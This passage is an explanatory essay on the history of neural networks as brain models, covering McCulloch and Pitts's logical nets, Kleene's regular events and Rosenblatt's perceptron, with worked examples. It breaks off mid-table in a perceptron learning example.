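# Were neural networks originally models of the brain, and does that history make them AI?

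## What is a neural network, and what would make it a model of the brain?

An artificial neural network is a system of simple connected units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, and the strengths of the connections determine the network's output for a given input. Today's general-purpose AI systems, including chatbots, run on such networks. The idea goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, Olshausen and Hillar describe the paper as the first attempt at a computational theory of mind rooted in neurons.

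A theory about brains became a technology, and people now draw on that history when they argue about whether the technology should be called "artificial intelligence". To follow the argument, readers need a rough idea of what a neural network is and what would make one a model of a brain.

### Neurons and units

A neuron is a nerve cell that specialises in communication. The human brain has about 86 billion of them, and a typical one in the central nervous system communicates directly with about 7,000 others, according to the online textbook *Neurophysiology*. Signals arrive mainly on branching fibres called dendrites and leave along another fibre, the axon. They pass from one cell to the next at junctions called synapses. A signal at an excitatory synapse moves the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane towards the point of firing, and a signal at an inhibitory synapse moves it away.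 These effects add up across the cell and over short stretches of time. If the total at the base of the axon reaches a threshold, the cell fires, and an electrical pulse runs down the axon without fading. The pulse is all-or-none, meaning that its size doesn't depend on the strength of the input, but stronger sustained input usually produces more frequent pulses. Synapses also change, and the neuroscientist Donald Hebb proposed that learning happens because connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons work together.

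That textbook picture was already known to be too simple sixty years ago. Frank Rosenblatt gave much the same account in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), his book on the trainable networks he named perceptrons, and then listed complications from a recent review of the physiology. Incoming signals interact in graded ways before any pulse starts. Different patches of a cell's membrane respond differently, and some appear to generate their own signals, so a cell may fire without outside input.

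An artificial unit keeps the adding-up and the threshold, and drops nearly everything else. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, a primer for biologists, describe the most common type. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, the number that sets how strongly that input counts. It sums the results, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. For three inputs:

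output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and the bias is −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, and adding the bias gives 0.7. If f is a threshold function, which gives 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one, the unit outputs 1, the artificial version of firing. If f is a rectifier, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, the unit outputs 0.7. If the first input changes to 0, the total drops to −0.1 and the unit outputs 0 with either function.

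The weights stand in for synapses and the bias shifts the threshold. But the match is only approximate, and some of the differences are there for engineers' convenience. A real neuron, under Dale's law, has the same chemical action at all its outgoing synapses, while an artificial unit can excite one neighbour and inhibit the next. Researchers moved from thresholds to smoother functions such as the rectifier partly because smooth functions make the weights easier to adjust.

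### Layers and training

Designers arrange units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden", and a network with more than one hidden layer is called "deep". The function f must be nonlinear. If each unit only passed on its weighted sum, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. With a suitable nonlinear f, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Depth helps because later layers can reuse what earlier ones have computed. In a network that processes images, the first layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects.

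The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. If the rectifier unit above should have output 1 instead of 0.7, its squared error is 0.09. Training calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to that effect. With a step size of 0.05, the weights go from 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3 to 0.83, −0.385 and 0.36, and the bias goes from −0.5 to −0.47. The output for the same inputs is now about 0.89. The third weight moved most because its input was the largest, which gave it the most influence on the output.

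In a deep network most units have no target of their own, since a training example specifies only the final output. Backpropagation works backward from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each unit's activity contributed to the error and how each weight should change. Engineers repeat this over small batches of examples until the error is low. The method works for very large networks. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units and 435 connections, while today's large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers, according to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024).

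### Three relations to the brain

A network can be a *brain model*, which is meant to explain how a brain produces some psychological function and is judged by how well it fits the facts about brains and behaviour. It can be a *brain-inspired method*, whose designer borrowed an idea from neuroscience but judges the result by how well it works. Or it can be a tool whose only remaining link to the brain is the word "neural".

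A network's equations don't reveal which of these it is. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) separates networks that help researchers analyse data, such as images and video, from networks that researchers train on complex tasks and then treat as candidate models of biological circuits. The unit in the worked example could belong to either kind. The two kinds differ in what someone claims about the network, and therefore in what evidence could count against that claim.

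Writers on deep learning disagree about how closely it still resembles the brain. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, traces the field's successes to principles from neuroscience. Etter finds it remarkable that these principles are enough to emulate advanced aspects of cognition, since the models omit so much of the brain, including most of its variety of cell types. Etter also calls the standard training procedure biologically implausible, meaning that real neurons, as far as we know, could not carry it out. François Chollet and Matthew Watson go much further in their textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), calling "neural network" an "extremely misleading name" that survives for purely historical reasons and saying that something like "layered representations learning" would have been better.

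These positions are closer than they sound, because Etter is describing where the ideas came from, while Chollet and Watson are describing the finished systems. A method can originate in neuroscience without ending up resembling a brain. However, Chollet and Watson's account of the history is weak. They trace the name to the idea of using graphs to encode meaning, but McCulloch and Pitts put "nervous activity" in the title of their 1943 paper, and Rosenblatt called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model". Modern networks may well have little to do with the brain, but we can't infer from that how neural networks got their name.

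### What counts for or against a brain model

Rosenblatt's book opens by defining a brain model as any theoretical system that "attempts to explain the psychological functioning of a brain" using established physics and mathematics, together with what anatomists and physiologists know about the nervous system. For instance, it might explain how an animal remembers or recognises something. Building a machine is optional, though it may help in finding out what the model can do. The model must be a system with known properties that can be analysed and that might share the essential features of a system nobody understands yet.

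The word "attempts" makes this definition easy to meet. A network is a brain model if its builder offered it as one, even if the evidence shows that it is a bad one, just as a refuted theory of the tides is still a theory of the tides.

Rosenblatt criticised an earlier style of theorising in which a theorist would choose a function, such as recognising a shape, design a circuit of idealised neurons to compute it, and then look for resemblances to the brain. Some of these circuits needed more neurons than a nervous system contains. Others would have stopped working if one connection were misplaced, and brains don't seem to be wired that precisely. The models predicted little beyond the function they were designed to compute. Many different circuits could also compute the same function equally well, so the success of one was no reason to think the brain used it.

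That last complaint is stronger now than it was in 1962. If a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, then finding a network that reproduces what people do is weak evidence that brains do it the same way. Stronger evidence requires a more specific match, such as in the pattern of errors, the course of learning, or the internal activity.

Rosenblatt wanted predictions in both directions between the nervous system and behaviour. In the abstract of *The Perceptron* (1958), he claimed that one could predict learning curves (how performance improves with practice) from neurological variables, and neurological variables from learning curves. In his 1962 book, he proposed testing the network with the same kinds of experiment that psychologists run on people and animals, and using any mismatches in the results to find where the model is weak.

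A model can leave things out and still be a good model. Rosenblatt said that perceptrons were not "detailed copies" of any nervous system and probably exaggerated some of its properties while suppressing others. Every model does this, so "real neurons are more complicated" isn't much of an objection until the critic shows that the missing complication matters to the function in question. A more serious objection is that the model's explanation relies on something neurons can't do, though how serious depends on what the model is meant to explain. If backpropagation is biologically implausible, that is a large problem for a network offered as a theory of how brains *learn* to see, but a smaller one for a network offered as a theory of what an adult visual system computes.

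Rosenblatt's remaining complaint was that nobody could check a proposed wiring diagram against real tissue, and he expected this to last unless the techniques improved "to a highly improbable degree". The techniques have since improved a great deal. Brad Aimone, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that for too long people could find some justification for "toy ideas" about cognition in the brain's complexity, because the data ruled out so little. He thinks that full-scale connectomes (maps of which cells connect to which) and better recordings of neural activity now make it possible to start discarding the bad ideas. Aimone advocates brain-inspired algorithms and expects the new data to favor them, which remains to be seen. The data could also count against them, so anyone who calls a network a brain model today runs a greater risk of being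 shown wrong than Rosenblatt did.

### What the words cover now

In current usage, AI includes machine learning, which includes deep learning. Chollet and Watson describe AI as "all attempts to automate human cognitive processes", which they mean broadly enough to include a spreadsheet. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program's behaviour is fitted to data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, also defines machine learning as a subset of AI and deep learning as a machine learning technique in its glossary. Most people who use these terms use them this way, and many say "AI" when they mean deep learning specifically.

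AI is broader than machine learning, which is broader than deep learning. Programs that follow hand-written symbolic rules are AI but not machine learning. Support vector machines, which often outperformed neural networks before computers and datasets grew large enough, are machine learning but not deep learning.

These definitions classify a system by what it does or how its makers produced it. The safety report's entry for AI, for example, covers machine-based systems that can perform tasks which typically require human intelligence. The report describes neural networks as "loosely inspired" by brains, but it doesn't require a system to resemble a brain to count as AI. A network can therefore be AI in the current sense even if it is a very poor model of the brain, and a network that models some small piece of nervous tissue fairly well may not be AI if it performs no useful task. Rosenblatt,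 who considered both categories, classed the perceptron as a brain model and said that inventing devices for "artificial intelligence" was not his main concern.

This leaves two questions. The first is what the founders of neural networks meant their networks to be. We can answer it from their papers, books and prefaces, which are often blunt, though the answer may differ from one founder to the next. The second is whether their intentions settle what to call today's networks. That depends on a premise the documents can't establish, that an inventor's intentions determine what a thing is, or what later people may properly call it. Anyone who uses the history to show that machine learning is AI, or that it isn't, has to argue for some version of that premise.

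## What were McCulloch and Pitts trying to explain in 1943?

Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) was a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist who wanted to explain how brains produce knowledge. As a student in 1917, he told a teacher that he hoped to find out what a number is, such that a person can know it, and what a person is, such that they can know a number. He left the first question to the mathematicians. In the 1920s he pursued the second by looking for the smallest units of thought, which he called "psychons".

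McCulloch later described a psychon as an event so simple that it either happened or didn't. It happened only if its cause had happened, so its occurrence implied something about the past. It passed this implication on to later psychons, and combinations of psychons amounted to more complicated statements about earlier events. A psychon therefore behaved like a proposition, a statement that is either true or false. Around 1929 McCulloch noticed that neurons behave in much the same way, since a neuron either fires or stays silent, and something has to make it fire. Perhaps psychons were nerve impulses, and the connections between neurons carried out logical operations. Piccinini (2004) points out in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* that the only records of this early project are passages in McCulloch's memoirs. The dates in them don't always agree, but if the order of events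 is right, McCulloch had a theory of mind first and later found that neurons fit it.

McCulloch knew real brains well. At Yale from 1934, he worked with the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne on the connections between areas of the cortex. They put strychnine, which excites nerve cells, on a small patch of a monkey's cortex and recorded the electrical activity elsewhere. If strychnine on area A produced spikes in area B, but strychnine on B produced none in A, then the connection ran only from A to B. Abraham (2002) describes these experiments in detail in *(Physio)logical Circuits*.

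McCulloch was stuck on his theory, partly because he didn't know enough mathematics and partly because of loops. If two neurons excite each other, a pulse can go round indefinitely, and in his notation an event in the loop seemed to cause itself. He suspected that such loops explained, among other things, the tremor of Parkinson's disease, so he couldn't leave them out.

McCulloch got help from Walter Pitts (1923–1969), who had taught himself logic. Pitts told friends that at about 12 he had read all of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. He ran away from home at 15, attended classes at the University of Chicago without enrolling, and studied with the logician Rudolf Carnap. He was still in his teens when he met McCulloch, around the start of 1942. Pitts lived with McCulloch's family for about a year and, by McCulloch's own account, did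 all the difficult technical work.

### Nerve networks before 1943

Pitts already belonged to a group that modelled networks of nerves. Its leader, the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky, wanted mathematical biology to relate to experimental biology as mathematical physics does to experimental physics. In his model, a stimulus builds up an excitatory factor and an inhibitory factor in a nerve fibre, at rates that depend on the strength of the stimulus. He used differential equations to describe how these factors change over time, which gave the fibre's level of excitation and so the frequency of its impulses. The group combined these model fibres into theoretical networks to propose mechanisms for conditioned reflexes, for telling a stronger stimulus from a weaker one, and for perceiving visual patterns. Alston Householder, a member of the group, worked out the steady activity of networks with loops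 under a constant stimulus. Pitts then gave a simpler and more general treatment, which also covered how such networks behave before they settle and the conditions under which they settle. He also posed the reverse problem of finding a network that produces a given pattern of activity.

Rashevsky expected the objection that his fibres were too simple to have anything to do with real ones. He answered that physicists study "material points" and "ideal fluids", which don't exist, and that their conclusions still apply to real things within limits, because real things share some properties with the idealised ones.

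Piccinini objects to dating neural network research from 1943, as people often do, because Rashevsky's group was working on it earlier. Rashevsky's networks were clearly models of the brain, which he offered as accounts of nerve tissue in the manner of physics. McCulloch and Pitts added logic and the mathematical notion of computation that Alan Turing had published in 1936. Rashevsky's equations described frequencies of impulses, and a frequency isn't true or false, so McCulloch's propositions had to be about individual impulses. Nobody in Rashevsky's group, including Pitts, had described networks in logical terms before McCulloch arrived, so Piccinini thinks the logical description was probably McCulloch's idea.

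### Five assumptions about nerves

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, built their theory on five assumptions:

1. A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
2. To fire a neuron, a fixed number of its synapses must be active within a very short time. The number doesn't depend on what the neuron did earlier or on where the synapses are.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
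4. One active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop the neuron from firing at that moment.
5. The connections never change.

The all-or-none law was standard physiology. The assumption about delays was a simplification, supported by the fact that long nerve fibres conduct faster than short ones, so distance makes less difference than one might expect. But McCulloch and Pitts also needed all the neurons to keep time with one another, as if a single clock drove the whole net. The logician Stephen Kleene stated this as a separate assumption in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation.

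They knew that the second and fifth assumptions were false. In their introduction, they describe how a neuron can't fire just after an impulse, and how its excitability may then rise above normal and sink below it before recovering. They also acknowledge that learning alters a net permanently. It's less clear whether they thought the fourth assumption was false. Piccinini counts it among those they admitted were false, but they wrote only that experiments hadn't yet settled whether inhibition blocks a neuron outright or just makes it harder to fire.

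They defended the simple assumptions with a set of theorems. For any net that works under one of the more realistic assumptions, they argued, there is another net that works under the simple ones and gives the same results, though perhaps later. In learning, for example, neuron 1 might be unable to excite neuron 3 until it has been active at the same moment as neuron 2. The substitute net reproduces this without changing any connection. The first time neurons 1 and 2 fire together, they start a pulse going round a loop, and from then on that pulse allows neuron 1 to fire neuron 3. Anyone who watched only the inputs and outputs would see the same learning.

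McCulloch and Pitts didn't think that animals learn this way. "Neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation," they wrote. They thought real learning was a lasting change that survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. A memory that exists only as a circulating pulse presumably wouldn't survive these. They used the theorems to show that their conclusions about logic held whatever the true mechanism was.

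### How wiring becomes logic

In their diagrams a neuron fires when at least two of its excitatory synapses are active and no inhibitory one is. By choosing how many synapses neurons 1 and 2 make on neuron 3, a designer decides which logical operation neuron 3 performs:

- For AND, each of the two neurons makes one excitatory synapse.
- For OR, each makes two.
- For AND-NOT, neuron 1 makes two excitatory synapses and neuron 2 makes an inhibitory one.

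| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | AND | OR | 1 AND NOT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 0 active: silent | 0 active: silent | 0 active: silent |
| fires | silent | 1 active: silent | 2 active: fires | 2 active: fires |
| silent | fires | 1 active: silent | 2 active: fires | 0 active, blocked: silent |
| fires | fires | 2 active: fires | 4 active: fires | 2 active, blocked: silent |

Neuron 3 responds one time step after its inputs, so the AND wiring corresponds to the formula N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) AND N₂(t−1), where N₃(t) means "neuron 3 fires at time t". When a neuron makes two synapses on one other neuron, the result is a pure delay, in which the second neuron repeats the first one step later.

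McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can't be wired to compute a plain NOT, because they fire only when something excites them, and a NOT neuron would have to fire whenever its input was silent. McCulloch and Pitts proved that, as a result, a net without loops can match a logical statement about past inputs only if the statement is false when all the inputs have been silent.

With that one restriction, the pieces can be combined freely. Kleene's memorandum gives a method for building a net that detects any pattern over a fixed stretch of time. Two input neurons over three time steps, for example, have 64 possible histories. The designer picks the histories that should trigger a response, builds one neuron to detect each, and joins the detectors with OR. This usually uses more neurons than necessary. For nets without loops, McCulloch and Pitts could thus solve the two problems they had set themselves,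 calculating what a given net does and finding a net that does a given thing.

### Why a touch of cold feels hot

Their worked example was an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold, with no warmth beforehand. The net for this has a heat receptor (neuron 1), a cold receptor (neuron 2), a neuron whose firing goes with a sensation of heat (neuron 3) and another for cold (neuron 4). The requirements, with time in synaptic delays, are:

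N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR [N₂(t−3) AND NOT N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) AND N₂(t−1)

The person feels cold if the cold receptor has fired twice in a row. The person feels heat if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then stopped.

Two more neurons make this work. Neuron A repeats the cold receptor one step late. Neuron B fires if A was active and the cold receptor wasn't, which means that the cold has just stopped. The cold-sensation neuron needs A and the cold receptor together, and the heat-sensation neuron fires if either the heat receptor or B does. These neurons fire at each step, for a touch that lasts one step and for a touch that lasts three:

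| Step | One-step touch | Three-step touch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold receptor | cold receptor |
| 2 | A | cold receptor, A |
| 3 | B | cold receptor, A, **cold sensation** |
| 4 | **heat sensation** | A, **cold sensation** |
| 5 | none | B |
| 6 | none | **heat sensation** |

The net correctly gives heat and no cold for the brief touch, and cold without any preliminary warmth for the longer one. But at step 6 of the longer touch, it also produces a flash of heat after the cold object has gone. The formula for N₃ gives the same result, so the fault isn't in the wiring. The flash contradicts McCulloch and Pitts's own description, in which a longer touch produces only cold. Requiring that the cold receptor was also silent at t−4 would remove it, and their method could easily build in that condition. The slip doesn't undermine the method, but it does suggest that they weren't treating the net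 as a hypothesis about skin, since someone who was would probably have checked what happens when the cold object goes away.

### A theory of knowledge

McCulloch and Pitts said that the same illusion could arise in other ways, with different receptors and correspondingly different nets. For any behaviour that a net can produce, indefinitely many differently connected nets can produce it too. At the end of the paper, they noted again that behaviour doesn't determine the net, though only one of the imaginable nets actually exists. Rosenblatt later criticised the whole approach for this reason.

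The illusion interested them for another reason. The heat neuron fires after real heat and also after a touch of cold, so its firing doesn't show which occurred. They thought that in brains generally, how well a perception matches the world depends on the wiring between the two. A net's wiring and current state determine its next state, but they don't always determine its previous state, because a neuron with OR wiring may have fired for any of several reasons, and a loop may still be carrying a pulse that entered it at some unknown time. They concluded that human knowledge must be "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time".

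McCulloch and Pitts also wrote that a psychon, a basic unit of mental activity, "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron". Because that activity is propositional, they concluded that the basic relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. They argued that psychiatrists never need a patient's history to make a prognosis, because the present state of the net determines what it will do next. They held that both the logical and the purposive aspects of mental activity were "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology". The evidence they offered for these claims about people was a theorem about idealised nets.

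McCulloch wrote to a Chicago physiologist that the theory left out all the ways nerves malfunction because these would lead to a theory of error, not a theory of knowledge. He later called his project "experimental epistemology", epistemology being the theory of knowledge. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, treats this interest in knowledge as central to the work. Kay thinks the work mattered mainly because it made the mind a respectable subject for laboratory science again, at a time when psychologists studied behaviour and most neurophysiologists avoided the topic.

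McCulloch wanted to know how any arrangement of neurons could amount to perceiving or inferring. A single working example is enough to answer that, even if no animal contains it, whereas an anatomist studying how a cat's cortex is connected has to find the actual wiring. Kleene claimed only that results like these show "it could be this way", and that the real process may be significantly similar.

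### What the nets can and can't compute

McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a net with a tape attached, plus the means to read it and write on it, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules while it reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. They claimed that a net on its own can compute only some of the same numbers. Their paper's only discussion of what nets compute is one short paragraph, in which they call the results "easily shown" but don't prove them. Writers on neural networks often report that they proved their nets equal in power to Turing machines, a mistake that Piccinini corrects. McCulloch helped to spread it by writing in a 1948 letter that the paper had shown that the nets could compute any computable number.

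A net without a tape can't compute everything a Turing machine can, because it has a fixed number of states. A net of 10 neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, since each neuron is either firing or silent, and its present state holds everything it retains about the past. Suppose that one input neuron fires some number of times in a row, then another does, and the net should respond only if the two runs are equally long. There are 1,025 possible lengths from 0 to 1,024 for the first run, so at least two of them must leave the net in the same state, and it will then respond identically to whatever follows. A larger net fails in the same way on longer runs. A Turing machine avoids this by keeping a tally on its tape.

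Kleene found the 1943 treatment of nets with loops obscure, so he started again and worked out exactly which input patterns nets can respond to. He defined a class of patterns that he called regular events. In the form that textbooks now use, these are the patterns that one can build from single moments of input by three operations: allowing either of two patterns, putting one pattern after another, and repeating a pattern any number of times. Kleene showed that for every regular event there is a net that can respond to it, and that no machine with a fixed, finite number of states, which includes every net, can respond to any other pattern. For example, "the input has fired an even number of times" is regular, and a net with a loop can keep track of it. The test for equal runs is not regular, so no net can perform it.

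This became one of the foundations of the theory of computation. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, credit the nerve nets as one of the first definitions of a finite-state machine. They also doubt that the missing power matters much, since a machine with finitely many states is "a better approximation to the idea of a physical machine". Brains are finite too, so the missing power isn't a reason to reject the nets as models of them.

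### Who took the theory up

Neurophysiologists mostly ignored McCulloch and Pitts's theory. It made no predictions they could test and was far from anything they could do in a laboratory. Even McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of it in their later experiments. Jerome Lettvin, a neurophysiologist and Pitts's closest friend, said that in a field with no theory, one might have expected even a strange one to stir people's imagination, but this "did not occur at all". The theory instead inspired future enthusiasts of what Lettvin called a new venture, artificial intelligence.

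Some of the paper's earliest readers were mathematicians and engineers. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, recommended it to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann (1945) used a version of the McCulloch-Pitts notation for the circuits in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a design for an early electronic computer. He compared the computer's memory and its arithmetic and control parts with the associative neurons of the human nervous system, and the input and output parts with sensory and motor neurons. By 1946 Turing was using von Neumann's notation in his own designs. Computer engineers now routinely build complicated logical functions out of a few simple elements. McCulloch and Pitts don't deserve all the credit for this, because Claude Shannon had independently shown in 1938 that logic describes electrical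 switching circuits, as Abraham notes.

Olshausen and Hillar trace both digital computers and neural networks to this paper. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly claims that the paper gave rise to both symbolic AI, which builds intelligent behaviour from explicit symbols and rules, and connectionism, which uses networks of simple units. This is plausible because the theory's logic and its network of neurons can each be used without the other. Descent from McCulloch and Pitts therefore can't distinguish neural networks from the symbolic programs that later became their rivals.

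McCulloch and Pitts couldn't have called their work artificial intelligence in 1943, since the term dates from 1955. McCulloch didn't embrace the field once it existed. According to Kay, he was much less interested in machines that try to think than in the principles by which thinking works.

### Brain model, or theory of mind in neural dress?

There is a straightforward case for calling the nets a brain model. McCulloch and Pitts started from the physiology of their day and tried to explain how nervous activity gives rise to sensation and thought. They published the work in Rashevsky's journal of mathematical biophysics, and Rashevsky said in 1945 that their theory rested more directly on experimental observations than some of his own earlier work. A few years after the paper, McCulloch said that they had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine". Their theory easily meets Rosenblatt's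 definition of a brain model, which requires only an attempt at explanation.

On the other side, McCulloch arrived at his atoms of thought before he brought in neurons, and he and Pitts acknowledged in the paper that they chose the physical assumptions "most convenient for the calculus". Lettvin went further and said that McCulloch knew the theory was "not even a caricature of any existing nervous process". If, as the equivalence theorems imply, the conclusions hold whatever the truth about inhibition, changing thresholds or learning, then discoveries about any of these can't count for or against the theory. That removes most of the ways physiology could have supported it.

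Some facts could still have counted against it. The theorems don't cover neurons that send graded signals, so the argument depends mostly on the all-or-none law. Kleene thought the law was close to the biological reality, but he pointed out that many processes of bodily control are partly continuous, such as breathing, which depends mostly on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. He expected that on-or-off devices could approximate the effects of such processes, though perhaps not efficiently.

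The weakest step is from the claim that logic can describe nerve impulses to the claim that each impulse has a meaning, as a proposition does. Piccinini argues that the first claim doesn't support the second. In Shannon's circuits, for example, two switches in series obey the logic of AND, but that is no reason to think they have ideas. McCulloch did have an answer of sorts. He held that an impulse refers to whatever caused it, as a proposition refers to what it asserts. But in a 1942 letter he said the same of any reaction that draws on stored metabolic energy and that something else triggers, which would include a muscle twitch. If muscles have propositions in this sense, then having propositions does little to explain knowledge.

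On balance, the nets were a brain model, though a weak one that McCulloch and Pitts built to serve a theory of mind. The phrase "theory of mind in neural dress" describes McCulloch's motives correctly but makes the neurons sound optional. The conclusions about eyewitnesses and psychiatric patients follow only if real brains resemble the nets in the ways that matter, and showing that such a mechanism is possible doesn't establish that. In *Neural networks*, an account of the early research, the theoretical neuroscientist Cowan fairly credits McCulloch and Pitts with establishing the legitimacy of formal models of brain mechanisms, "if not their veridicality".

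On either reading, the paper was about people rather than engineering, and its examples were a skin illusion and failures of memory. It explained little about how a brain comes to have the right connections. Its fifth assumption fixed the wiring in advance, so the designer had to supply it for each net.

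## What did Rosenblatt mean by calling the perceptron a brain model?

McCulloch and Pitts assumed fixed wiring, so someone had to design each of their nets. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, instead took networks with largely random wiring and asked what they could learn. By March 1961, when he dated the preface to his book, he had been doing this for about four years, and he thought many scientists had misunderstood the point of it.

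In the preface, Rosenblatt gave three reasons for the perceptron's bad reception. His early reports had lacked mathematical rigour, and the newspapers had covered the first announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The third reason, which he thought might matter most, was that critics took his programme for another engineering project on pattern recognition or "artificial intelligence". He replied that the programme was "not primarily concerned with the invention of devices" of that kind, but with the physical structures and principles behind "natural intelligence". He called a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition", useful for finding the physical conditions under which psychological abilities emerge.

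He then added that inventors of pattern recognition machines and AI systems were free to use his principles wherever these proved useful, so his denial was about his own purpose. In his last chapter he suggested that brain models might one day give computers "eyes and ears", and he expected his methods to merge eventually with those of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote programs that solve problems by rules of thumb.

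### What he wanted to explain

Rosenblatt had studied social psychology at Cornell, done research on schizophrenia, and built his own digital computer for his doctoral thesis on measuring personality. These details come from the biographical note to *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (Rosenblatt, 1958), his article for his laboratory's magazine. According to the note, he had become convinced that psychology would get a sound theory only when people better understood the biophysics of memory and thought.

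Rosenblatt wrote that he first proposed the perceptron to find a mechanism for memory that could explain the psychologist Karl Lashley's findings. When Lashley removed parts of animals' cortex, their performance got worse in general, roughly in proportion to the amount removed. If each memory had its own place, they would have lost particular memories instead. Rosenblatt soon decided that he couldn't explain how a brain stores things without also explaining what it stores, so he extended the model to cover perception as well.

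His 1958 paper in *Psychological Review* sets out two views of memory. On the first, the brain stores a coded image of what the animal saw, like a photographic negative, and recognises something by comparing it with the stored images. On the second, experience changes the connections between cells, and a similar stimulus later takes the altered paths and produces the right response without any stored image. Rosenblatt took the second view, which he called the "connectionist" position. On this view, each association may involve a large share of the cells, so removing some of them should make the animal slightly worse at everything without erasing any particular memory, which is what Lashley found.

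### Wired to a plan or wired by chance

Rosenblatt borrowed two words from genetics to name two ways of building a brain model. He used *monotypic* for the one he criticised, in which the theorist picks a function and designs one particular circuit to compute it. His main example was the nets of McCulloch and Pitts. He thought this approach had produced useful mathematics but disappointingly little biology. He objected that the circuits were unrealistic in size and precision, made no predictions and could not be checked against nerve tissue. He also objected that the theorist must start with a full account of an organism's responses, which nobody has for any species, and that a detailed wiring diagram yields no general laws of organisation because it describes at best one individual.

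In a *genotypic* model, the theorist specifies only rules for generating networks. A rule might give each unit six excitatory and four inhibitory connections from randomly chosen places. The theorist then works out what such networks do on average, so Rosenblatt needed probability theory where McCulloch and Pitts had used logic. He thought that genes probably constrain a brain's wiring in a similar way, through biases and prohibitions, without specifying every connection.

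The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had already objected to Donald Hebb's theory, which was of the same kind. He argued that if each individual uses different circuits to recognise the same shape, nobody can ever explain behaviour by a detailed neural mechanism. Rosenblatt answered that physicists face the same situation in statistical mechanics, where they derive the steady behaviour of a gas from the disorderly motion of its molecules. This is a good answer as long as the ability in question depends on large numbers of interchangeable cells.

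Rosenblatt described experiments in which researchers cut a frog's optic nerve and the fibres grew back to their original places in the brain, even though they seem completely scrambled within the nerve. He concluded that real nervous systems must combine specific wiring with chance, in unknown proportions. His policy was to begin with as few constraints as possible and add them one at a time, so he used the perceptron's random wiring as a starting point and didn't claim that brains are wired at random throughout.

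### How a perceptron responds

The simplest perceptrons have three kinds of unit. *Sensory units* form an artificial retina, and each one is on if light falls on it. *Association units* receive excitatory and inhibitory connections from randomly chosen points on the retina. An association unit fires if its active excitatory connections outnumber its active inhibitory ones by at least its threshold. The *response unit* adds up the signals from the association units that are firing, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, which Rosenblatt called its value. It gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Learning changes only these values, while the connections from the retina stay fixed.

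In one simulation, the retina had 400 points, and squares and triangles each covered 80 of them. Each of the 300 association units had six excitatory connections, four inhibitory ones and a threshold of 3. When a fifth of the retina is lit, such a unit has about a 5% chance of firing, so a triangle switches on about 14 units. A second triangle in almost the same place switches on many of the same units, so what the perceptron has learned about the first carries over to the second.

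The carry-over disappears when the triangles are far enough apart to share no points on the retina. The chance that a given unit responds to both is then about 1 in 6,000, so only about one network in twenty would contain any such unit.

Rosenblatt insisted on studying the perceptron together with an environment of stimuli and a person or mechanism that decides when to change the connections, which he called the reinforcement control system. This system could strengthen whatever response the perceptron gave, push it towards the right answer on every trial, or correct it only after a mistake. He proved that correcting only mistakes finds a correct setting of the connections whenever one exists, but that pushing on every trial may not.

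### Learning by correcting errors

The perceptron learning rule taught in textbooks is a simplified version of this last method. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should compute OR, so that it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, including a constant input of 1 whose weight is the bias, and outputs 1 only if the total is above zero. All the weights start at 0.

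If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every active input. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule subtracts 1 from each of those weights. The constant input is always active, so every correction changes the bias. If the output is correct, the weights stay the same.

The trainer presents the four cases in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, over and over. The unit makes four mistakes:

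| Pass | Inputs | Total | Output | Should be | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
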